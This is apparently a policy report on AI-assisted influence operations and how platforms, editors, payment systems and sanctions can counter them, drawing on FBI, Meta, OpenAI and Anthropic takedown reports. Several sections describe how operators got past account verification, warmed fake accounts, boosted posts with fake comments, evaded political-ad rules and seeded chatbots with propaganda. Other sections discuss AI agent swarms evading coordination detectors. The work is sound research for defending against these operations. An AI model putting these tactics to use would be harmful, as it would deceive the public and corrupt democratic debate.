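In 2022, the deputy editor-in-chief of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, led the development of Meliorator, software for creating and running fake accounts. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation that gained access to the software. According to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an operator chose a type of persona, and the program filled in a name, location, biography and political views. Some personas had full profiles and did most of the posting. Others were nearly blank and mainly liked posts. A third group drew on data collected from the web and built up followers.

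When X emailed a verification code to a new persona, the message went to a server the operators ran, and the software returned the code automatically. This worked because the operators owned the email domains. They could also create as many addresses as they liked under those domains, so passing X's email check cost them almost nothing per account.

The Russian bot farm's reliance on two email domains became its weak point. On 9 July 2024, the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized both domains and obtained warrants to search 968 accounts that depended on them. The operators had bought the domains from an American provider, and the department said that using them for the FSB broke US sanctions law. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* reports that the court ordered Namecheap to point the domains at FBI servers. In an affidavit, the FBI predicted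 that the operators would stop receiving the codes they needed to pass X's checks and could not open new profiles with those addresses.

Doppelganger could get around the action against its websites, two months after this seizure, by publishing the same articles at a new web address. An existing X account is harder to move because X sends any new verification code to the email address on file, which the FBI now controlled.

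X had suspended many of the accounts before the seizure and suspended the rest afterwards, so the seizure's effect is hard to isolate. The announcement came too soon to show whether the operators rebuilt. Nothing obvious would have stopped them from registering new email domains elsewhere and creating more personas. The sellers in the 2013 study were less exposed to this kind of seizure because they confirmed most of their accounts with ordinary webmail addresses, and no court would seize a service like Hotmail to stop a bot farm.

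Platforms can look for this pattern without a court order. An unfamiliar email domain with hundreds of new accounts deserves a review but not an automatic block, because universities and companies also run their own email. According to the FBI's advisory, the software made every persona report the same browser details to X, so platforms can search for those too.

### A thousand accounts for Malaysia

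Anthropic links the Malaysian platform with built-in warming, which it tracks as GTG-84005, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company that sold access to it. The platform also regularly renewed the IP addresses and cookies of its fake X accounts. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning browser.

The company used Claude to build the dashboards that controlled the network. Users could set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. The operators had loaded census data and millions of voter records covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The dashboards showed millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures. It rated the campaign Category Two because it saw no sign that real communities had picked up the material.

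Anthropic banned the account used to build the system. But warming software is ordinary code, and any copy already installed could probably keep running without Claude. Only X could remove the 1,000 accounts. Anthropic does not report how long they lasted, so it is unclear whether the warming worked.

### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about AI data centres, blaming them for higher electricity prices and strain on the grid. News coverage treated the announcement as a removal, but Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear what action X would take. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, notes that X mentioned its policy of suspending such accounts and only vaguely implied that it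 had suspended them.

The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, searched for the 200 accounts and found 59. Those 59 had published 90 posts over a few days in January and received no engagement. It is unknown whether the other 199,800 accounts in the farm were spam accounts, held for sale or kept for a later campaign.

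Outsiders cannot tell how well X's defences worked. The accounts posted in January and X disclosed them in late August, so they may have survived for seven months, or X may have suspended them within days without announcing it at the time. Outsiders could tell which if they had the accounts' creation and suspension dates. Before 2022, Twitter often gave researchers data on the networks it removed.

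### Can platforms still detect accounts run by AI?

Meta remains confident in its usual detection methods because they rely on signals, such as connections between accounts, that it thinks are hard to hide completely even with AI.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect fake accounts to become harder to counter as operators adopt AI swarms. They use "swarm" to mean AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, vary their wording and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for activity too similar to be a coincidence. Agents that write in different styles and post at different hours would remove much of that similarity.

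Meta's evidence comes from real operations, but it omits the networks Meta didn't detect and covers little use of agents. Meta also can't always identify fake accounts by their behaviour. The 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan had done almost nothing it could analyse. Meta caught them partly because software had given them names that no Hindi speaker would use, some of them unpronounceable. A language model could have generated ordinary names, which would have removed that clue.

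Schroeder and colleagues base their case on how existing detectors work, laboratory studies of cooperating agents, and the persuasive ability of language models. They separate documented trends from projections, and their claim about evasion is a projection because they did not run a swarm against a platform's detectors. They still recommend constant monitoring for unusual coordination, which they argue makes an attack more expensive and more likely to fail.

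Other findings give each side some support. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 X accounts that used language models to write natural-sounding replies about American elections. Fluent text alone did not hide the network from outside researchers, but X had not stopped the campaign by the time they published. According to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, the security firm Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X roughly halved their posting volume between 2024 and 2026, while posting more slowly and with more images. Operators evidently want to look less like bots, but these findings don't show whether their accounts now survive longer.

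The two positions are partly about different signals. Varied writing defeats a detector that compares posts, but it doesn't hide a shared device, a shared email domain or 200 accounts opened in the same week, all of which Meta relies on. An operator can vary these too, but has to pay for more phones and suppliers, whereas different wording is nearly free. The disagreement is therefore about whether agents can keep these signals as varied as the posts, at a price operators will pay.

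A controlled test could answer much of this. With a platform's consent, as in 2013, researchers could open several hundred accounts that post only harmless material, half run by agents and half by simple scripts. The platform's detection staff would not know which accounts were in the test. Meta's confidence would look justified if the agents' accounts lasted about as long as the scripted ones, but if they lasted several times longer, that would be the first solid evidence for the swarm argument.

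Platforms could also estimate how many accounts they miss by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a platform finds 500 fake accounts in a debate, outside researchers find 100, and 50 appear on both lists. The platform caught half of the researchers' sample, which suggests that about 1,000 exist in total. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same carefully run accounts, so it could not replace the controlled test.

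### Identity checks

If detection weakens, platforms could ask for more proof before they trust an account. The FBI's advisory suggests confirming that a human being created and operates each account, much as banks check their customers. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger proof of origin but warn that no way of checking that users are human is a complete solution. Millions of internet users have no identity documents, biometric checks put privacy at risk, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules may deter bots, but they endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

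The table lists what each check requires. The judgments about agents are inferred from those requirements, and thorough testing could show that some of them are wrong.

| Check | Can an agent pass it? | Cost to anonymous users |
|---|---|---|
| Email code | Yes, without help | Small |
| CAPTCHA | Often, and it can pay a person to solve the rest | Small, though some disabled people struggle with the puzzles |
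| Phone code | Yes, wherever sellers offer numbers | High where the law ties each SIM to a name |
| Location label | Yes, if the label relies on an IP address or phone number that the operator can rent | High for exiles, since it reveals where they live |
| Device attestation | Only with a genuine device, which somebody has to supply | Moderate, because the platform may be able to link one person's accounts |
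| Identity document | Only with a borrowed, stolen or forged one | Very high if the platform keeps the name |
| Proof of personhood | Only with a credential from a real person | Depends on who issues it and what the platform learns |

Device attestation uses a security chip in a phone or computer to confirm that a request comes from genuine hardware running unmodified software. It doesn't identify who or what is using the device, so an agent that controls a real phone will pass. Attestation still makes fake accounts more expensive because the operator has to buy phones. If a platform allowed five accounts per device, the Port Ansel contractor would need 40 phones for its 200 accounts. Used phones at $50 each would cost $2,000, compared with about $20 for 200 British verification codes. If the platform also blocks a device whenever it catches one of its accounts, the contractor has to keep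 buying phones. These measures also cause problems for families that share a phone, people with older or modified devices, and anyone who buys a blocked phone second-hand.

In a proof-of-personhood system, an issuer checks that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, then gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the person can show a platform that they hold one without revealing their name. The contractor would need 200 people, and replacing them would be much harder than replacing domains.

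An operator could still rent credentials from people who need the money, or buy them from a corrupt enrolment agent, like the Indian sales agent accused of activating SIMs in customers' names. If a credential worked on many platforms, a seller could also spread its cost across them, as vendors of verification codes already do. Schroeder and colleagues propose asking people to verify again periodically to curb hijacking. This would also make renting more expensive, because the operator would have to go back to the person each time.

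Anonymous users would have to trust the issuer to keep its records secure and to resist demands for them. A dissident would have good reason to refuse a credential if a hostile government ran the only issuer. Platforms could reduce the harm by accepting several issuers and letting people without a credential keep posting to their followers. They could require a credential only for accounts that want to be recommended to strangers, or that share devices and sign-up patterns with a suspicious group. An anonymous resident of Port Ansel could then criticise the terminal without a credential, while the contractor would need 200 real people before its invented residents could reach the rest of the town through recommendations.

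## Reaching a real audience

An account can pass every check and still have no readers. Residents of Port Ansel will see the contractor's posts only if they follow one of its accounts, belong to a group where it posts, or are shown the posts by a platform's ranking system. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator who devised the Breakout Scale, as saying that operators who can generate content but cannot distribute it credibly are "going to struggle getting it across".

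| Route | What the contractor would do | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bought likes and views | Pay a seller to make a *Gazette* post look popular | The platform |
| Fake comments | Have its accounts argue under the post, so that the ranking system treats it as lively | The platform |
| Advertising | Pay to show the post to people in Port Ansel | The platform's ad reviewers |
| Influencers | Pay or flatter a popular local angler into mentioning the terminal | The influencer |
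| Planted articles | Offer a regional paper a column by an invented expert | The editor |
| State media | Supply stories to a government's broadcaster | The broadcaster, which usually shares the aim |
| Search engines and chatbots | Publish pages that turn up when someone asks about the terminal | The search or AI company |

### Seventy websites and one radio station

Most of the influence content Anthropic found in 2026 drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest genuine reach came through state media, including FM and shortwave radio and global television. Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience, which may explain some of the low engagement.

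Anthropic rated the French agency's 70 news sites and the Malaysian platform's thousand accounts only Category Two. The Central African operation involved a single Claude account, but Anthropic rated it Category Four because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the material daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it.

The radio operation did not have to find an audience. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group had created and funded the station in 2017. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by trading airtime for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists. None of the suppliers in the Port Ansel script could have cut off this route. The government could have cut it off, but most of the output Anthropic sampled favoured the government.

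A station that repeats its owner's message hasn't been fooled, so only pickup by other outlets counts as a breakout in Nimmo's sense. Anthropic gives no listener figures, and individual items in state media can have small audiences. When Anthropic matched Claude's output to what Russian outlets published, one match was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and another was copy that went out on air. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had the same story appear in several Russian and Moldovan outlets, so that each seemed to confirm the others.

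### Likes, views and comments

Ranking systems use likes, comments and shares to predict what will hold people's interest, so fake engagement can raise a post's ranking. It also influences readers directly, because 300 likes make a local post look like something the town cares about.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has repeatedly bought engagement from commercial sellers and counted how much stayed online. *Falling Behind* (2019) reported that €300 bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, about four-fifths of which were still online four weeks later. *Social Media Manipulation 2020* reported that the same sum bought 1,150 comments, 9,690 likes, 3,726 shares and 323,202 views. More than 98 percent of this engagement was still online after four weeks, or 92 percent if views are excluded.

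These figures are several years old, and the mix of purchases changed too much between the two experiments to show a trend in prices. They also measure what it costs to make a post look popular, not how many people see it. A platform could display a bought like but ignore it when ranking the post, and outside researchers can't tell whether it does.

Comments are more useful to an operator than likes because they can contain an argument, and language models have made them easy to tailor. KPBS (2025) describes an operation that OpenAI called Sneer Review, which generated both posts and the replies to them. The operation also wrote critical comments about a game, then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

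The Israeli for-hire network that Meta removed in 2026 did this on a larger scale. Its operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which automated comments appeared under posts by a few main accounts to get the platform to show those posts to more people. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations or activists. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the network created brands that criticised candidates and spread claims about the "Islamization" of the country. It also used a small cluster of accounts to target New York's mayoral campaign by commenting and posting in local Facebook groups.

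About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, and 32,500 followed its Pages. The operators spent only about $100 on advertising. Their own 1,044 Instagram accounts could account for very few of the Instagram followers, but the operators could have bought more, and Meta does not estimate how many followers were real people. Meta explains the purpose of the fake comments but does not measure how much reach they added. It could measure this by comparing how often its system recommended the main accounts before and after it discarded the fake comments.

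### Advertising

An advertiser doesn't need followers. It pays the platform to show an ad to people chosen by place, age or interests. Meta blocks most of Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them, but other influence networks got theirs through.

| Network | Ad spending | Followers | Spending per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-Spanish, aimed at France and seven African countries | $21,400 | 189,600 | 11 cents |
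| Russian, aimed at Hungary | $1,400 | 15,200 | 9 cents |
| Russian, with the invented Burke Institute | $6,400 | 400 | $16 |
| Russian, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | $27,600 | 64,600 | 43 cents |

The last column is a rough comparison, not the price of a follower. Some followers may be fake, some may follow more than one account, and some came without seeing an ad. Ads also reach people who never follow anyone. Still, the Burke Institute stands out for having only about 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram after spending $6,400 on advertising. Besides its fictional analysts, the operators had invented an index of national sovereignty and placed fabricated research papers on genuine academic hosting sites. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the institute.

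Meta links the French-Spanish network to freelancers who were probably working for Russian clients. To avoid the rules on political advertising, the network ran patriotic ads with no political content and gathered followers who liked them. It then showed those followers political material in unpaid posts, which an ad reviewer would not have seen. The network aimed at Hungary ran political ads without declaring them as political.

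### Invented experts and reporters

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that got material into real news outlets.

The Russian campaign, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" through an invented woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians.

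The campaign's widest success began with an email that the operators claimed to have sent to schools in May 2026, posing as the education authority for Lima, Peru. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

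By the time the story reached Poland, almost everything in it was true. A Polish editor who checked would have found a real school and a real event. But the school had been deceived into holding the event, so the easiest way to stop the story was for the school office to phone the education authority.

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation it has placed at that level (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The rating depends on the reaction of one politician, who was unlikely to have admired Bandera beforehand, and that reaction didn't change any policy. OpenAI also warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, so AI explains little of the campaign's reach.

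The operators' experience may explain more of their reach. OpenAI found signs of a connection between one operation and Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. Anthropic linked the operator behind the Central African radio scripts to the same organisation.

The Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, used AI more directly. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then to draft emails pitching them to editors under seven invented names. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that most of the fictional writers had American biographies and that the operators gave them social media accounts. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

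The same operators also generated batches of social media comments pushing similar politics, but these drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed, OpenAI likewise sees that those that got into real outlets tended to reach further. The scale partly explains this pattern, because it ranks pickup by mainstream media above any amount of spread on social networks, but the difference in visible engagement doesn't depend on the scale.

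Some outlets were deceived more than others. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) mentions a small Florida newspaper that published a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins". Hoskins also posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section that anyone can join and staff do not review before publication, so posting there was closer to opening a social media account than to getting past an editor.

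### Text written for search engines and chatbots

A chatbot can pick up propaganda from its training data or from web searches it runs to answer a question. The main test case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, and some researchers suspect they are intended mainly for AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, phrasing each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33 percent of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

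Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found a much smaller effect. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site. They attribute most of this to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, so a search finds little except propaganda.

The two results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had pushed, and a third of its prompts came from a user trying to misuse the chatbot, so its result measures how chatbots perform under adversarial conditions. Neither study shows how often ordinary people ask such questions, and the chatbots they tested have since been replaced.

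If data voids are the main problem, a small town is more exposed than a widely covered war. Thousands of reliable pages discuss Ukraine, but a resident who asks a chatbot whether the Port Ansel terminal would pollute the harbour might get an answer based largely on the *Gazette*. An AI company could reduce the risk by telling users when an answer relies on a single, recently created site. The French agency also wrote for search rankings, but got little observable engagement.

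### What platforms and editors could check

Platforms already ask some political advertisers to prove who they are. The French-Spanish and Hungarian cases suggest that a check limited to declared political ads is easy to avoid. Platforms could verify every advertiser who spends more than a small sum, whatever the subject. That limit would have to apply to the combined spending of linked accounts. If the operators behind the Hungarian campaign had spread their $1,400 evenly over the six Facebook accounts that Meta removed, each account would have spent about $230, no more than a small business might.

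A freelancer with genuine papers can also pass verification on a client's behalf, though investigators then have a real person to question. Platforms can look for other warning signs without burdening honest advertisers. For example, the Burke Institute's operators targeted mainly France but paid for some ads in Guatemalan quetzales. A platform could also review any Page that gains its followers through ads on one subject and then switches to politics. Where opposing the government is dangerous, platforms should keep advertisers' names from the public.

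Discounting engagement from new accounts would make fake comments less useful without deleting anything. Suppose a ranking system ranked posts by number of comments. A *Gazette* post has five comments from residents and 60 from the contractor's new accounts, while a post about a lost dog has 30 from residents with long-established accounts. If comments from accounts less than 90 days old count a tenth as much, the *Gazette* post's total drops from 65 to 11, and the lost-dog post ranks higher.

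The contractor could respond by warming its accounts for 90 days, which would cost $5.40 an account, or $1,080 for 200, at the proxy prices assumed earlier. An age rule would therefore mostly delay the contractor, and it would reduce the reach of genuine newcomers. A better version would also give less weight to accounts that keep appearing together under posts by the same few users, the pattern that "Mother-Child" produces. Some fan clubs behave like this too, but they would lose only some reach, a much smaller harm than a mistaken suspension.

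Editors have an easier check than either of these because they deal with writers one at a time. The Iranian operation placed an average of about eight articles per outlet, so vetting one unknown contributor could have prevented several. Middle East Monitor could have stopped 21 articles by vetting four people. An editor can ask for a video call, the name of a previous editor and a bank account in the writer's name. Searching for the writer's name also helps. Iran Journal reports that the byline "Michael Harrison" had already come to notice in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

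These checks have limits. AI-generated faces and voices may soon make a video call weak evidence of identity. Some genuine writers need a pseudonym, though an editor can know a writer's identity without printing it. Small outlets, which often publish free columns because they can't afford staff, are the least likely to make the calls. The researchers at the Social Research Center were real people who would have passed any identity check, but they did not know who employed them. In such cases an editor has to ask who funds the organisation.

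### Agents and one-to-one conversation

Agents reduce the work of seeking attention from influencers and editors. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States, which is cheaper than hiring the influencer. An agent could do the same with many influencers at once, or send each of 500 editors a column tailored to their paper's readers. If one editor in 50 accepted, the operator would have ten published columns.

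Those editors would also receive pitches from every other operator with an agent, and from honest writers using the same tools. They could print no more columns than before, and residents would spend no more time reading about a port. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports OpenAI's finding that one Russian campaign's impact depended more on the reach of its accounts and on coordination, and making more content does not provide either.

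Some researchers think this view focuses too much on broadcasting. An agent can talk to one person for months, remember what they care about and raise the terminal only after they trust the agent. A private message doesn't need a ranking system to promote it. Paying people to hold thousands of such conversations used to be too expensive for most operators.

There is evidence that people will keep talking to accounts that use AI. Digital Watch describes a romance scam, run from Cambodia, that used manual prompting and automated chatbots to sustain conversations with young men in Indonesia. Opponents of Iran's government used an agent to imitate an activist, and it held live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently suspected nothing.

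In both cases, though, the operators already had the other person's attention when the conversation began. The scammers used a fake dating agency, whose customers wanted to talk to strangers. The activist's contacts believed they were talking to someone they knew. By contrast, the Iranian network that posed as Americans messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, without success. Conversation seems to work well for keeping attention but poorly for getting it. The counter-view would gain support from a political campaign that started with strangers, had no such lure and still kept a substantial share of them talking for weeks, but none of these cases did that.

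The distinction matters less when the target is small. The Port Ansel contractor needs to win over only five of nine councillors, and councillors expect messages from residents they don't know. Platforms can limit how many strangers a new account may message, but nine messages would fall under any reasonable limit. The councillors' best protection is to invite residents who write often about the terminal to a public meeting and note who doesn't attend.

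## Contractors, payments and sanctions

The shipping company has to pay its contractor, and the contractor has to pay for codes, proxies and accounts. Cutting off these payments, or the people who receive them, might disrupt the operation more than removing another domain. The best evidence for this comes from research on email spam.

### Thirteen banks behind the spam

In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, traced spam from the message to the sale. Over three months in 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites behind them. They grouped the shops that sold drugs, copies of luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programmes, which are businesses that pay spammers a commission and handle the orders. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which banks authorised 76, and their card issuer could tell them which bank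 had acted for the seller.

Only 13 banks appeared in the study, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. Other stages were also concentrated, and one Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domains. But sellers could replace a domain or server faster than a bank. A new domain cost under a dollar and a rented server as little as $30 a month. An account for accepting cards took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers could not find a provider that would open one in less than five days. They placed orders for another four months and found only one new bank.

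Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks on such a list. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could find another bank.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. Brand owners began to buy from the shops and complain to the card networks, which could identify the seller's bank and fine it. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the effect in *Priceless* (2012). They followed 40 programmes for two years, completed 429 orders and obtained records of about 170 complaints.

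In all but a few cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then looked at their next order from the same programme and compared it with what happened when an account fell out of use without a complaint.

| Next order from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
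| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks but seldom stopped them from taking payments. For drug sellers, orders failed slightly less often after a complaint (13 percent) than without one (18 percent). For software sellers, orders failed 38 percent of the time after a complaint and 18 percent of the time without one, though the 38 percent figure is based on only 16 accounts.

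Other evidence supports the result for software. One large manufacturer pursued every programme it could find and complained about each new account the programmes opened. OEMPay, a programme that sold software, told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", referring to the trade in pirated software.

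Changing banks was also expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants often hold back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. Some drug sellers began asking buyers for identity documents to spot test purchases. One spammer complained that only about 10 percent of orders now went through.

Sellers found ways around the complaints too. Only a brand's owner could complain about copies of its products, so two software programmes stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's titles and kept their accounts. Drug sellers disguised their business by using the wrong codes for card networks' merchant categories. They coded close to 90 percent of sales correctly in 2010, but only about 30 percent by the end of the study. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

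### An operation without customers

A spammer earns money only when the public pays, which in Western countries meant paying by Visa or MasterCard. The *Gazette* sells nothing, and its sponsor funds it. If that sponsor is a Russian government office hiring a Moscow firm, the money does not have to pass through a Western bank.

Payment pressure can still affect an operation's purchases, but these are small. At the prices given earlier, the contractor's codes cost about $20 and its proxies $360 a month, which looks like ordinary small-business spending. The seller, however, receives thousands of such payments, as with spam. Researchers could repeat the 2011 method on verification-code vendors by buying one code from each and recording who processes the payment.

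A similar bottleneck is less likely for fake accounts. Buyers of pirated software were ordinary consumers, and sellers who switched them to PayPal or Bitcoin did badly, but buyers of fake accounts are more willing to pay in cryptocurrency. Complaints also depend on the seller having broken a rule, and selling a verification code may not be illegal in many countries. Britain's ban on supplying SIM farms could give banks and card networks a clearer reason to act.

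Advertising is the purchase platforms can monitor most easily, because they collect the payment themselves. *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*, published in August 2026 by the Israeli security institute INSS, describes services that pay with a stranger's card in return for a commission. Platforms could therefore check whether supposedly unrelated advertisers share a card or an unusual card issuer. Marketing agencies also pay on behalf of many clients, so platforms should ask about a match before suspending anyone.

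### Influence for hire

Many operators are registered companies, including the French advertising agency LKM Company, the Istanbul technology firm BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri and IntelEye in Tel Aviv. INSS also names two Chinese marketing firms, Shanghai Haixun Technology and Shenzhen Haimai Yunxiang Media, which distribute pro-Chinese articles through fake news sites. Google has been unable to identify who hired them but thinks they may share a customer.

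*The Kremlin's New Contractors* (Shekhovtsov, 2025) compares Russia's use of private firms with Western intelligence services' practice of buying research from companies to expand "without permanently enlarging their own bureaucracies". Using a contractor also lets a government deny involvement. To a bank, such a firm's invoice for "communications services" looks like any other invoice.

Some people who work on influence operations do not know who the client is. The local researchers at the Russian-run Social Research Center apparently believed in their project. Punishing such workers would be unfair and achieve little, but telling them who the client is might make some leave or talk to investigators. Requiring agencies to name the final client in any contract for political work would help honest staff find out earlier.

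In Port Ansel, the shipping company paying for the campaign is the easiest party to reach because it has licences, shareholders and bank records. The contractor is abroad and could close its company at any time. If the law required sponsors to declare paid campaigning on planning decisions, prosecutors could compare the declarations with the invoices. The law should exempt small sums, both to spare residents who pay for leaflets the paperwork and because a government could abuse a broader law to target its critics.

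### Sanctions on the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog

The EU has sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, since 2023. On 16 November 2026 it listed the firm again, along with 24 employees, under rules aimed at operations against the EU. According to Martin (2026), *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*, Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24, and the earlier and newer EU rules have similar practical effects. The newer rules also let the EU ban dealings in physical infrastructure such as servers. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, says the listing followed its own investigations into the firm.

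RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported on 23 July 2026 that the EU had sanctioned Vladimir Tabak, the director of ANO Dialog. The sanction came after ANO Dialog's campaign around Armenia's June election, so that campaign is not evidence of whether the sanction works.

The Social Design Agency is a better test of sanctions, and three years of them did not stop it. In 2026 it resumed Doppelganger's advertising and ran new networks. Its money comes from the Russian state, and staff who live in Moscow can do without European bank accounts. Sanctions coverage is also uneven. A blogger on the Ukrainian site LB.ua complains that Ukraine's own register lists only two of the firm's employees.

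Sanctions affected the agency's suppliers more than the agency itself. They helped justify both the American domain seizures and the Dutch server raid, and they create a risk for any European company that knowingly rents the agency a server.

Sanctioning individuals might also discourage recruits. The 24 include caricaturists, people who monitor the news and a system administrator, and some of them may want to work or travel abroad. Nobody has shown that any of them resigned. The firm's stolen files could help show whether any did, if researchers have staff lists from before and after Britain's sanctions.

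### What exposure does to a firm with other customers

Bad publicity can help the Social Design Agency's business. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's “Doppelgängers”*, used hacked correspondence to describe a folder that the contractor's staff compiled for Russia's Presidential Administration. It held politicians' reposts of a false story that a yacht had been bought for Ukraine's president, along with articles debunking the story. The contractor presented the debunks as proof that its work had been noticed. Lyndell nevertheless concludes that the team, which numbers in the hundreds, has had more failures than successes.

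A takedown report that describes an operation as a sophisticated threat could therefore help a contractor justify its next budget. Figures showing how few people saw the material would be harder to present as a success. Leaked files can make the client doubt the contractor, as the Kremlin's questions after the 2024 theft suggest.

A firm with ordinary customers has more to lose from being named. Alarum's shares fell sharply after the action against its proxy business, but the action brought both publicity and the loss of the product, and Alarum sold proxy connections rather than influence campaigns. No comparable public record exists for LKM Company, BBS or IntelEye. Their revenue and client lists a year after exposure would show whether naming such firms works.

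### Disrupting the market for criminal services

INSS proposes targeting the businesses that supply influence campaigns instead of pursuing campaigns one by one. It describes influence operations as a market in which governments create demand, contractors produce campaigns, and criminals provide hosting, proxies, accounts and ways to pay. Because fraudsters are the main customers for those services, INSS concludes that removing influence networks will not bankrupt their suppliers, but that action against the suppliers will weaken both influence operations and fraud.

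Its recommendations include joint task forces, diplomatic pressure on governments that shelter criminals, lawsuits, indictments and extradition. It proposes ranking suppliers by the number of operations they serve and targeting the most widely used ones. It also proposes sanctioning cryptocurrency exchanges and payment processors that handle the proceeds, as the United States did with Suex and Garantex. Its boldest idea is to make criminal services unreliable without shutting them down, for example by corrupting lists of accounts for sale or undermining the escrow services that let strangers trade.

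The proposal is worth taking seriously because authorities can act against a hijacked proxy network without judging anyone's political speech or knowing who ordered a campaign. Not needing to know who ordered it matters because the EU could not attribute 65 percent of the foreign manipulation it detected. If a raid prevents enough fraud to cover its cost, any disruption to propagandists is an additional benefit.

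INSS faults earlier American operations for hitting one supplier when the client could buy from another. The main objection to its own plan is that the same can happen. INSS cites the action against IPIDEA as a model, but that proxy service recovered within months. The spam research suggests that authorities would have to pursue every replacement as persistently as the software manufacturer did.

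Much of the supply chain isn't criminal. Doppelganger used mainstream hosts, and the agencies that sell campaigns are often lawful companies. INSS shows at length that spies and criminals use illicit services, but gives fewer examples from influence operations. One case is an Iranian hacker who matched proxies to purchased accounts, presumably for phishing. INSS also warns that action against a host can harm innocent customers who share its addresses. Tampering with proxy networks could harm the households whose devices the networks use.

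*Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025) starts from what criminologists call crime as a service, in which specialists sell tools and skills to people who lack them. Some charge a monthly subscription for bots. Others take a share of the client's gains, for instance when the client bets against a company's shares and then commissions false stories about it. Political clients often pay through opaque transfers or cryptocurrency.

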